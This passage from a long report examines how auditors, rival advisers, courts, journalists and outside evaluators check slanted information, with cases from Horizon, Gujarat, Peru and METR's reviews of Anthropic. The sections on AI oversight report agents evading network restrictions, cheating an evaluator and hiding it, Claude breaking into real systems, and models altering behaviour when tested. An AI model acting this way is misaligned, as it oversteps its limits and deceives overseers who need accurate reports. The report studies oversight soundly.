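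Suppose the minister has only one adviser. The minister must decide what share of the work to put out to tender, from 0 to 100%, and has no idea which share is best. The adviser knows the best share but would always like the figure to be 10 points higher. If the minister believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 points to each. The adviser can credibly convey only whether the best share is below or above 30%. The minister then chooses the middle of that range, 15% or 65%. An adviser who knows that the best share is exactly 30% wants 40%, which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by lying. If the adviser's bias were 25 points or more, he could not credibly convey anything.

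Krishna and Morgan show that adding a second expert always helps if the two experts are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. A debate in which the experts can rebut each other may reveal the whole truth. But in an earlier version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan (1999) found that two sufficiently extreme experts reveal nothing, even when their biases are opposed.

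Many real claims fall between proof and cheap talk, because lying is possible but risky or expensive. In *Competition in costly talk*, Vaccari (2023) models two opposed parties for whom bigger lies cost more. In the equilibria he considers reasonable, both sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate. When their reports conflict, the decision-maker knows that at least one is false and that the truth lies between them. But only part of the information comes out, and the decision is sometimes wrong.

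A minister might also stop listening to one side. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) consider a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. The risk of pushing the decision past what he wants keeps the biased adviser honest. If a false report would move the decision by more than twice his bias, lying leaves him worse off than telling the truth. But a leader with more sources reacts less to each, so a lie overshoots less and becomes more tempting.

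In a simple case, the leader and each adviser have one yes-or-no clue about the best share to tender, and all the clues are equally accurate. A lone adviser is honest if his bias is at most 12.5 points. When a second honest adviser joins, the limit drops to 10, so an adviser with a bias of 11 points would no longer tell the truth.

As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader therefore first drops the loyal adviser, to keep the informed one honest. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser and returns to the loyal one. Anyone steering the minister could exploit this by making the best-informed critic look more biased than he is, since a perfectly rational minister would then stop consulting him. The critic can best protect himself with verifiable evidence, such as the hospital logs, which are worth reading whoever produces them.

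The model assumes that the leader knows each adviser's bias. Karakoç's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (2022) finds that when the leader doesn't know the biases and is worried enough about extreme advisers, one adviser may be better than two. A minister who suspects that an AI system has hidden loyalties would therefore not necessarily benefit from consulting a second one, even from another developer.

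### Oppositions and fire alarms

An opposition party, like a losing bidder, has a motive to challenge the winner's decisions, but it rarely has the staff to read a ministry's files. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, explained how legislators can oversee agencies without reading the files themselves. In what they called "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect agencies on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and sue, and then respond to the complaints. Fire alarm oversight takes legislators less work because the people with most at stake do the searching. A legislature that relies on it may control an agency that it seems to ignore.

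For the ministry's contract, the alarm might be a letter from the losing bidder to an opposition member of parliament. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that disaffected interests will invariably sound the alarm, but individual legislators must still decide whether to intervene. Legislators who receive complaints every week have to guess which ones are valid, and each may hope that a colleague will take on the tedious ones. An opposition also wants votes, and few voters care about patient-records software until it fails.

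Suppose the member does question the minister. The minister's officials draft the answer, searching the files with the same AI system that wrote the briefings. The opposition has its own motives but depends on the ministry for information. Unless it gets the regional evaluation from the hospitals or the bidder, its challenge will rest on what the minister has already read.

### Advisers who argue, and Team B

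Leaders can also arrange opposition among their own staff. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that advisers covering the range of interesting options argue for them in front of the American president. He did not think this would happen naturally, so someone would have to find an advocate for each neglected option, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and watch for malfunctions, of which he identified nine. George gave this job to the president's national security assistant, on condition that the assistant did not also advise on policy, defend it in public, carry it out or look after the president's personal power. In a reply, I. M. Destler of the Brookings Institution doubted that an assistant limited to this role would have enough influence.

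The resources George meant included access to the president, allies in Congress, and analysts. Advocates who lack them may speak without effect. The notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* cite an account of how policymakers "domesticated" devil's advocates during the Vietnam War. They also cite Destler's work on President Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. Only the Army really wanted the weapons, but no president had reviewed the issue because neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the bureaucratic consequences of recommending a change. It took a formal study system to bring it up. A later review, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, concludes that devil's advocates help somewhat against conformity, although the idea is seriously difficult to put into practice.

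In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let three groups of outsiders examine the same data as the government's analysts. President Ford's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had urged this because it thought the official estimates understated the progress of Soviet strategic weapons. Two groups worked on technical questions. The third, which most people mean by "Team B", worked on Soviet objectives. According to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team's mandate was to see whether a good case could be made that these objectives were more ambitious than the official estimates indicated.

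The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reviewed the process without judging whose estimates were right. The committee approved of outside criticism and found that the two technical groups had contributed constructively, with give-and-take on both sides, but that there was little such exchange on Soviet objectives. It concluded that choosing members from only one segment of opinion had predetermined the result. The intelligence agencies had made things worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents, and somebody had leaked one-sided accounts to the press.

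Team B made serious mistakes of its own. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed systems for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that some might therefore already be in operation. It also expected many more Backfire bombers than the Soviet Union built. The historian and former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff later reviewed the record in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong.

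The difference between the groups is roughly what the theory predicts. Technical claims about missiles and air defences are easier to test against data than claims about what Soviet leaders wanted. In the debate on objectives, nobody had the job of making the best case that Soviet aims were modest either. The exercise cast the official analysts as doves, but they held a wide range of views. A minister who hears from one advocate and one neutral official may split the difference and move toward the advocate. The committee's remedy was to keep using outside critics but choose them from across the range of opinion and supervise them more closely.

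### Burying the other side

Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no party can drown out another with useless messages. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), by the American law professor Wendy Wagner, describes what happens when parties can. Wagner uses "information capture" more narrowly than this report does, to mean gaining control of regulatory decisions through excessive information and the burden of dealing with it.

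American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. A court can strike down a rule if the agency neglected an important comment, and it will often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency. A company that might sue therefore has good reason to put every conceivable objection and technical study on the record. The company pays to produce this material but not for the time everyone else spends reading it. Unlike courts, which limit the length of lawyers' briefs, agencies have to accept comments of any length.

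The agency's staff then spend their time on the issues that the best-funded commenters raise. Environmental and consumer groups have to master the same record in order to reply. Many can't afford to and drop out, so the agency hears mostly from one side. No one has concealed or falsified anything, so a sceptical reader can't draw conclusions from what a party has withheld.

Wagner and two colleagues later examined ninety Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its proposals, industry had over a hundred times as many informal contacts with it as public-interest groups did. Public-interest groups filed comments on only about half the rules. This is good evidence of unequal participation, but it does not show how many rules would have been different if more groups had taken part.

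The health ministry's incumbent could do the same by answering a request for outage data with 9,000 pages of server logs. This response would comply fully with the request and include the decisive page, but the rival would have to pay engineers to find it. AI makes such documents easier to write, but it also makes them easier to read, which could help a small rival more than a large ministry. A ministry that uses one AI system to condense everything can handle the volume, but it then depends on that system to pick out the page that matters.

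### The Post Office and its computer

Britain's state-owned Post Office runs most of its branches through subpostmasters, self-employed people who had to cover any shortfalls in their accounts. In 1999 it began to install Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Horizon had bugs that could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded the money from subpostmasters and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon. The Post Office itself had prosecuted about 700 of them.

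Criminal courts are the most purely adversarial process in most countries, and every defendant in the Horizon cases strongly wanted the truth about the system to come out, but most of the theory's other conditions were missing.

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical. Courts then fell back on a presumption that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical decision-maker would have asked why the Post Office had produced no error records in its Horizon prosecutions. The presumption instead allowed a court to treat their absence as a sign that there were no errors.

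Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that could rebut the presumption. The law required prosecutors to disclose anything that might help the defence, but the Post Office was the investigator and the supposed victim as well as the prosecutor. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for Horizon data before her trial in October 2010. A few days before it began, Post Office lawyers received a Fujitsu note about a bug that had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, but they did not give it to her defence. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

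In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that Fujitsu's main expert witness had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The people the witness had helped to convict did not see this advice until late 2020. The evidence could be verified, but the party that wanted it had no access to it. The drug companies that can't publish results about each other are in a similar position.

Resources were also badly unequal. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, could not afford a lawyer when the Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He lost in 2007, and the order to pay £321,000 in costs bankrupted him. Many others pleaded guilty to false accounting because the Post Office would then drop a theft charge, so no court tested Horizon in their cases. Helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else had reported such problems. Hundreds of people had pieces of the same evidence,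 but each had only their own unexplained shortfall with which to question a national computer system.

Parliament did not make up for this. Some members of parliament, led by the Conservative James Arbuthnot, took up constituents' complaints and pressed the Post Office into hiring the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012. Second Sight reported problems with Horizon the following year, and the Post Office ended the firm's work in 2015. Ministers mostly relied on the Post Office's own assurances when they responded to these concerns. Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Conservatives had all been in government during the prosecutions, so no major party had a clean record from which to attack the others.

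A civil case finally discredited the Post Office's account. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, had formed a campaign group in 2009, the year the trade magazine Computer Weekly first reported on Horizon. He and 554 others sued together, which let a judge see that the same thing had happened in hundreds of branches. A company that funds lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds paid for their lawyers and a computer expert. During the case, the Post Office and Fujitsu had to hand over thousands of internal error records, including a log of known errors whose relevance the Post Office had disputed. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that staff could alter branch data remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

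In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that its bugs had caused false shortfalls. The claimants had settled days earlier for £57.75 million, of which lawyers and funders took about £46 million. The Court of Appeal overturned thirty-nine convictions in April 2021. Most of the others stood until 2024, when Parliament passed a law quashing them after a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry.

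Horizon therefore supports the sceptics' belief that opposed parties can expose a falsehood, but the exposure took twenty years. The falsehood was also easier to suspect than a slanted briefing, because each innocent subpostmaster knew that he or she had not taken the money and that something was wrong with the figures. The bidder that loses the health ministry's contract knows only that it lost, as most bidders do, and its lawyers would have to suspect the briefings before they could ask a court for the files behind them.

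## Auditors and inspectors

A national audit office has a legal right to see a health ministry's files, and it routinely examines some of them every year. Unlike a losing bidder's lawyers, its auditors can do this without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

The auditor picks a sample of records, so that the ministry or company cannot choose which ones get tested, and checks each against evidence outside the organisation's own books. The auditor might check cash against a letter sent directly by the bank, and stock by walking around the warehouse. The auditor then reports to someone who can act on the findings. Britain's National Audit Office reports to Parliament, where a committee with an opposition chair questions the officials responsible.

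### What a sample can catch

Auditors can often catch false records with a small random sample, without knowing who falsified them or why. If 5% of a ministry's invoices are false, a random sample of sixty has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them.

When a ministry slants its briefings by omission, an auditor who traces every sentence to its source will find them all correct, and checking more briefings will only make them look more trustworthy. To find the slant, the auditor has to start from the files and check which of them reached the minister. Financial auditors do this too, for example by picking delivery notes in the warehouse and looking for the matching sales in the accounts. Their task is easier because accounting rules require every sale to appear, whereas no rule requires a short briefing to mention any particular evaluation, so officials can defend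 each omission on its own.

A pattern of omissions is harder to defend than a single one. Suppose the files hold forty hospital evaluations, twenty favouring the incumbent supplier and twenty favouring its rival. If fourteen of those favouring the incumbent reached the minister, but only five of those favouring the rival did, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred times. Unlike a count of the minister's decisions, this test needs no baseline, but someone must read all forty evaluations and judge which supplier each one favours. The two groups must also be similar in quality, since a good briefing should leave out bad evaluations.

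### Factories in Gujarat

Most auditors are paid by the organisations they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories shopped around for auditors. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were presumably making up the readings. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and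 barely read them.

All 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions took part in a two-year experiment. In each region, the researchers randomly chose half of the factories for a new system with four changes:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
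- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of readings on unannounced visits, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

The researchers also had the same agencies check some factories under the old system. Auditors there falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. Under the new system, false reports fell to about 6%. Auditors' readings under the old system were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the new system closed 50% to 70% of that gap. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one.

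The factories responded by polluting less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system. The dirtiest factories reduced their pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who chooses, pays and checks them. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the improvement, although non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right. The second agency in Gujarat also had a physical quantity to measure. A ministry could copy the random assignment and central payment fairly easily, but checking a briefing would require a second person to read the same files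 and write another one.

### Village roads in Indonesia

For his 2007 paper *Monitoring Corruption*, the economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment on audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before work began, he told a random group of villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit them, when the usual chance was about 4%. The auditors did come, and the results were read out at open village meetings.

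Olken measured theft independently because officials who steal can also write convincing receipts. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about local prices and villagers about wages. Olken then calculated missing spending as the difference between what a village said it had spent and what the road should have cost.

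Missing spending was about 28% in villages with the usual audit risk and about 19% in villages that expected to be audited for certain. Olken also tried to strengthen checking by villagers, with hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money and, in some villages, anonymous comment forms. These measures had little effect on average. They reduced theft of wages, which villagers would notice in their own pay, but hardly reduced theft of materials, which made up most of the cost.

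The threat of an audit reduced theft by roughly a third, but officials who knew that auditors were coming still took about a fifth of the money. Some adapted, since more of their relatives got jobs on the projects in audited villages. Someone who had planted a hidden loyalty in the ministry's briefing system might likewise move the slant to whatever the auditors don't sample. If the slant came from drift, there would be nobody to deter, so an announced audit would do little about it unless officials tidied up their procedures in advance.

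### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

Large listed companies face many more checks than a ministry's briefings do, including those by outside auditors, regulators, investors who bet on falling share prices, reporters and thousands of employees. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors revealed about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, about 7%. Employees (17%), the media (13%) and industry-specific regulators (13%) each revealed more, although most of them had no formal duty to look for fraud.

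These figures understate what auditors do. An auditor who makes a company correct its accounts before publication has stopped a false statement without revealing a fraud, and auditors may deter other false statements. The figures still support the sceptics' preference for many kinds of check, because no single group found even a fifth of the cases.

The study could count only the frauds that came to light. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many went undetected. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, and a 2002 criminal conviction, later overturned by the Supreme Court, put it out of business as an auditor. Its remaining clients had to find new auditors, and investors and reporters also examined these clients closely.

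Suppose the share of companies committing fraud, F, was the same among Andersen's former clients as among other companies. If ordinary checks catch a fraud with probability p, and the extra scrutiny catches it with probability s, outsiders will see fraud at a share Fp of ordinary companies and a share Fs of former Andersen clients. Dividing Fp by Fs cancels the unknown F and leaves p/s, which the economists put at about a third. Since s cannot be more than 1, p cannot be more than p/s, so by their estimate ordinary checks catch at most about one fraud in three. The economists estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 14%.

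The method fails if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies. The paper's tests found no sign that they were, but the worry is natural because Enron was an Andersen client.

A detection rate of a third does not fit well with the idea that covert steering would almost certainly be exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that each fraud runs for two years. If the checks together have the same chance of catching it each quarter, that chance is about 5%, and about 44% of four-year campaigns would survive. If the missed frauds survive because none of the checks can detect them, more time doesn't help, and about 67% would survive. The Andersen episode fits the 44% figure better, since the evidence was there once people had a reason to look. Either way, the sceptics can reasonably expect many long campaigns to fail, but not nearly all.

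The comparison also makes auditors look better than they are, because securities fraud usually involves a false or misleading statement that someone can test. But a one-in-three chance of prison may deter most people who would consider tampering with a ministry's software.

### Audit firms and their own AI tools

Auditors increasingly use AI to read contracts and to choose which transactions to examine. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Britain, published a review of how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including AI ones. The firms had processes for testing tools before release and tracked how widely audit teams used them, but they did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality.

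An AI tool that reads every transaction may find things that a sample of sixty would miss, so the tools have not necessarily made audits worse. But if a firm's tool consistently overlooked one kind of problem, its teams would overlook it at every client, and a firm that doesn't measure quality would have trouble noticing. The audit could also lose its independence if the tool ran on the same model as the system that wrote the client's records.

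### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers now have outside reviewers too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe, and METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of them. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much anyway. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

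METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked its argument without access to most of the records behind it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had drawn on more material, including redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic also had the right to veto the 2026 review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

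The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Because of these examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them. But like the health minister, readers of the public version had an account that could be accurate in every sentence and still leave too favourable an impression.

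METR later had much better access to Anthropic's records. For about eleven weeks up to late October 2026, it interviewed staff and analysed internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Nobody can tell how much the better access explains this more critical finding, because the October and November reviews covered different risks.

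The public can check less of the work that came from this better access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

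In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says she thinks outsiders should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view, partly because companies could otherwise hire friendly evaluators without anyone knowing. She also argues that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Gujarat's auditors could be caught lying because the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. No such limit defines "low risk", so two honest reviewers can read the same files and disagree.

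### Who pays, and who can act

One arrangement in the AI industry closely resembles Gujarat's old system. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider with roughly an employee's access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models. None of these arrangements assigns reviewers at random, so a developer can still choose its own.

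Developers have also been negotiating how much outsiders may publish. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026) says that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes one of them, Apollo Research, describing its terms. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

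Even an excellent report may change nothing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) points out that outside evaluators can examine an AI developer and warn about it but cannot stop it. The paper defines control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. By this standard, the Gujarat regulator had control because it could cut off a factory's water and electricity. An audit office lacks control if it reports on the patient-records contract a year after the minister signs it.

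### Records the system did not write

Tracing works because two records of the same event rarely contain the same error unless the errors have a common cause. A bank has no reason to repeat a company's mistake about its cash, and an inspector who digs a hole in a road can measure the gravel without relying on the receipts. If one AI system writes the briefing, the list of sources it considered and the explanation of why it left some out, an auditor who compares them can check only whether the system is consistent.

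Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how useful a separate record can be. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions between May and July, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised network traffic in May, but nobody read the record properly or understood what it meant until an audit in July.

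*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic then searched its own records for similar behaviour. An AI-run search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth case. Preparing for the outside review therefore helped reveal this case before METR had read any of the transcripts.

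Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. No human team could read so many, but a model that reviews transcripts from its own family of models may share those models' blind spots or favour them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. That review may well catch mistakes, but it cannot count as an independent check on Claude.

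Better access does not fully solve this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI. When the maker of a sentencing tool claims a trade secret to prevent inspection, a court could solve the problem by forcing disclosure. But some recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to their weights and training logs does not overcome this. He offers the pattern across the six cases as a hypothesis, because he rated them all himself and the most capable systems in his sample also had some of the weakest oversight arrangements.

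An auditor could adapt Gujarat's unannounced back-checks to test such a system on its ordinary work, where it is less likely to detect a test. The auditor could ask a random fifth of hospitals for copies of everything they had sent the ministry that year, then have people compare these with the minister's briefings. If the sample included the region that wrote the evaluation favouring the rival, the hospitals would send the auditor that evaluation, however low the ministry's system had ranked it.

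## Journalists and whistleblowers

Unlike an auditor, a reporter can't usually demand a health ministry's files and needs somebody to hand them over. But the ministry doesn't choose or pay reporters, they can publish without its consent, and a story that embarrasses a minister attracts readers. In the study of American corporate fraud, employees and the media each revealed more cases than auditors did. Anyone covertly steering a ministry would therefore want to keep both quiet, and economists have worked out what that should cost.

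### The price of silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a government that pays news outlets to suppress proof of its failings. Outlets can't fabricate news in the model, so the government only has to hide true stories. Outlets that publish the same story share its audience equally.

Suppose ten outlets obtain proof that someone has slanted the ministry's briefings. The story would earn £300,000 for an outlet that published it alone, or £30,000 for each outlet if all ten published. To suppress the story, the government must pay every outlet at least £300,000, because any one of them could earn that much by publishing while the other nine stayed silent.

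| Outlets with the story | Each one's earnings if all publish | Payment each needs to stay silent | Total cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £300,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| 3 | £100,000 | £300,000 | £900,000 |
| 10 | £30,000 | £300,000 | £3,000,000 |

If the government values silence at £2 million, it will pay three outlets to stay quiet but not ten. It also won't pay only some of the ten, because a single outlet that publishes makes the other payments worthless.

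Buying the silence of all n outlets costs the government n × τ × a, where a is what the story would earn a sole publisher and τ is what the government must spend to get one pound of benefit to an outlet. The table uses a τ of 1, which would let the government afford up to six outlets. If secrecy and the risk of prosecution raised τ to 2, it could afford only three.

Besley and Prat expect τ, the transaction cost of influencing an outlet, to be low when the outlet's owner has other businesses that the government can help. Until 2003, for example, the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three biggest national newspapers, and governments could help it by subsidising new cars. Common ownership also lowers n, the number of independent outlets. Ten titles with one owner cost no more to silence than one title, because the same owner controls what they all publish.

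In another version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on investigations. Every newsroom can find the easy stories, but only the few best-funded ones can find the hard stories, and the government can afford to buy those few outlets. With the table's figures, a story comes out only if at least seven outlets can find it. A slant spread over forty-eight accurate briefings is hard to find, so only one or two outlets may be able to expose it, even in a country with hundreds of newspapers.

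Besley and Prat checked their predictions against data from 88 countries. Where the state had a large share of the newspaper market, corruption was worse and the head of government had been in office for about twelve years on average, compared with about five elsewhere. They call this evidence crude and do not claim it shows causation. The effect could also run the other way, since a leader in office for twelve years has had longer to take over the newspapers.

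### Bribes in Peru

Peru in the 1990s had opposition parties, courts and a private press. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed people in all three. He demanded receipts and secretly filmed many of the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000.

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed politicians, judges and television channels. The politicians he needed for a majority in Congress cost him less than $300,000 a month in total. Judges cost about $250,000 a month, although this is partly a guess because the records are incomplete. Television channels cost more than $3 million a month. The channel with the most viewers got $1.5 million a month, while most politicians got between $5,000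 and $20,000 each.

Montesinos needed only some of the politicians and judges. In 2000 Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch sides, two more than he needed, so none of them could hold out for a high price. Three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to decide a case. But he needed every widely watched channel, because any one of them could broadcast what the others were hiding.

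This fits Besley and Prat's model quite well, but it isn't a clean test. Channel owners were richer than judges, so smaller sums would not have tempted them. Montesinos was also paying for more than silence, since his $500,000-a-month contract with Channel 2 let him review each day's news before broadcast.

Montesinos had another method for an owner who refused to sell. In 1997, Channel 2, then owned by Baruch Ivcher, reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later said that he had turned down $19 million some months earlier. This method also had drawbacks, as the seizure led to protests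 in Lima and criticism from the US House of Representatives.

Montesinos left one private channel alone. This was Channel N, a cable news service with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to the newspaper El Comercio, whose owners cared greatly about its reputation. Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape from his office that showed him paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. In September 2000 two opposition congressmen obtained the tape and played it at a press conference, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people without subscriptions. The other channels then showed it too, although Montesinos had threatened their owners. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

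In Besley and Prat's basic model, one free outlet is enough to inform voters, because they assume that every voter hears what any outlet reports. In Peru, however, Channel N and a few newspapers had criticised the government for some time with little effect. When only Channel N broadcast an opposition candidate's press conference, Montesinos remarked that the event "never existed".

McMillan and Zoido give several reasons why the tape had more effect. It was much harder to deny than a newspaper's allegation. The economy was weak, and Fujimori had just won an election that many people thought he had rigged. Because the tape was shown on television, viewers also knew that everyone else had seen it, which matters because few people will protest if they expect to be alone. Even so, exposure does not always work. In Ukraine that same year, an opposition politician released recordings of President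 Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass his opponents. Thousands of people demonstrated, but Kuchma stayed in office.

Exposing the ministry's briefings would be harder than exposing Montesinos, because a chart of which hospital evaluations reached the minister is much less gripping than a film of a man counting out banknotes.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, did not need to buy up the press, because for years the authorities treated its critics as suspects.

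The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. In February 2016 a group of short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, published a report under the name Zatarra that accused the company of involvement in money laundering. The short sellers had a strong motive both to look for wrongdoing and to exaggerate it. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspicions of forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office, using documents from Pav Gill, a lawyer who had worked there. That October it published internal records that suggested much of Wirecard's business with outside partners was fake. Many of the customers listed in the records told the paper they had never heard of the partner that supposedly handled their payments.

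The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. According to the Financial Times, EY for several years did not ask a Singapore bank directly about the large sums Wirecard supposedly held there, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. After another firm, KPMG, could not verify Wirecard's partner business in a special audit, EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing, and the company collapsed within days.

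BaFin, the German financial regulator, acted against Wirecard's critics. In February 2019 it banned new bets against the company's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against Financial Times journalists and short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists after Wirecard collapsed. The short seller Marc Cohodes called Wirecard a classic example of "messenger shooting" in GlobalCapital's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters*.

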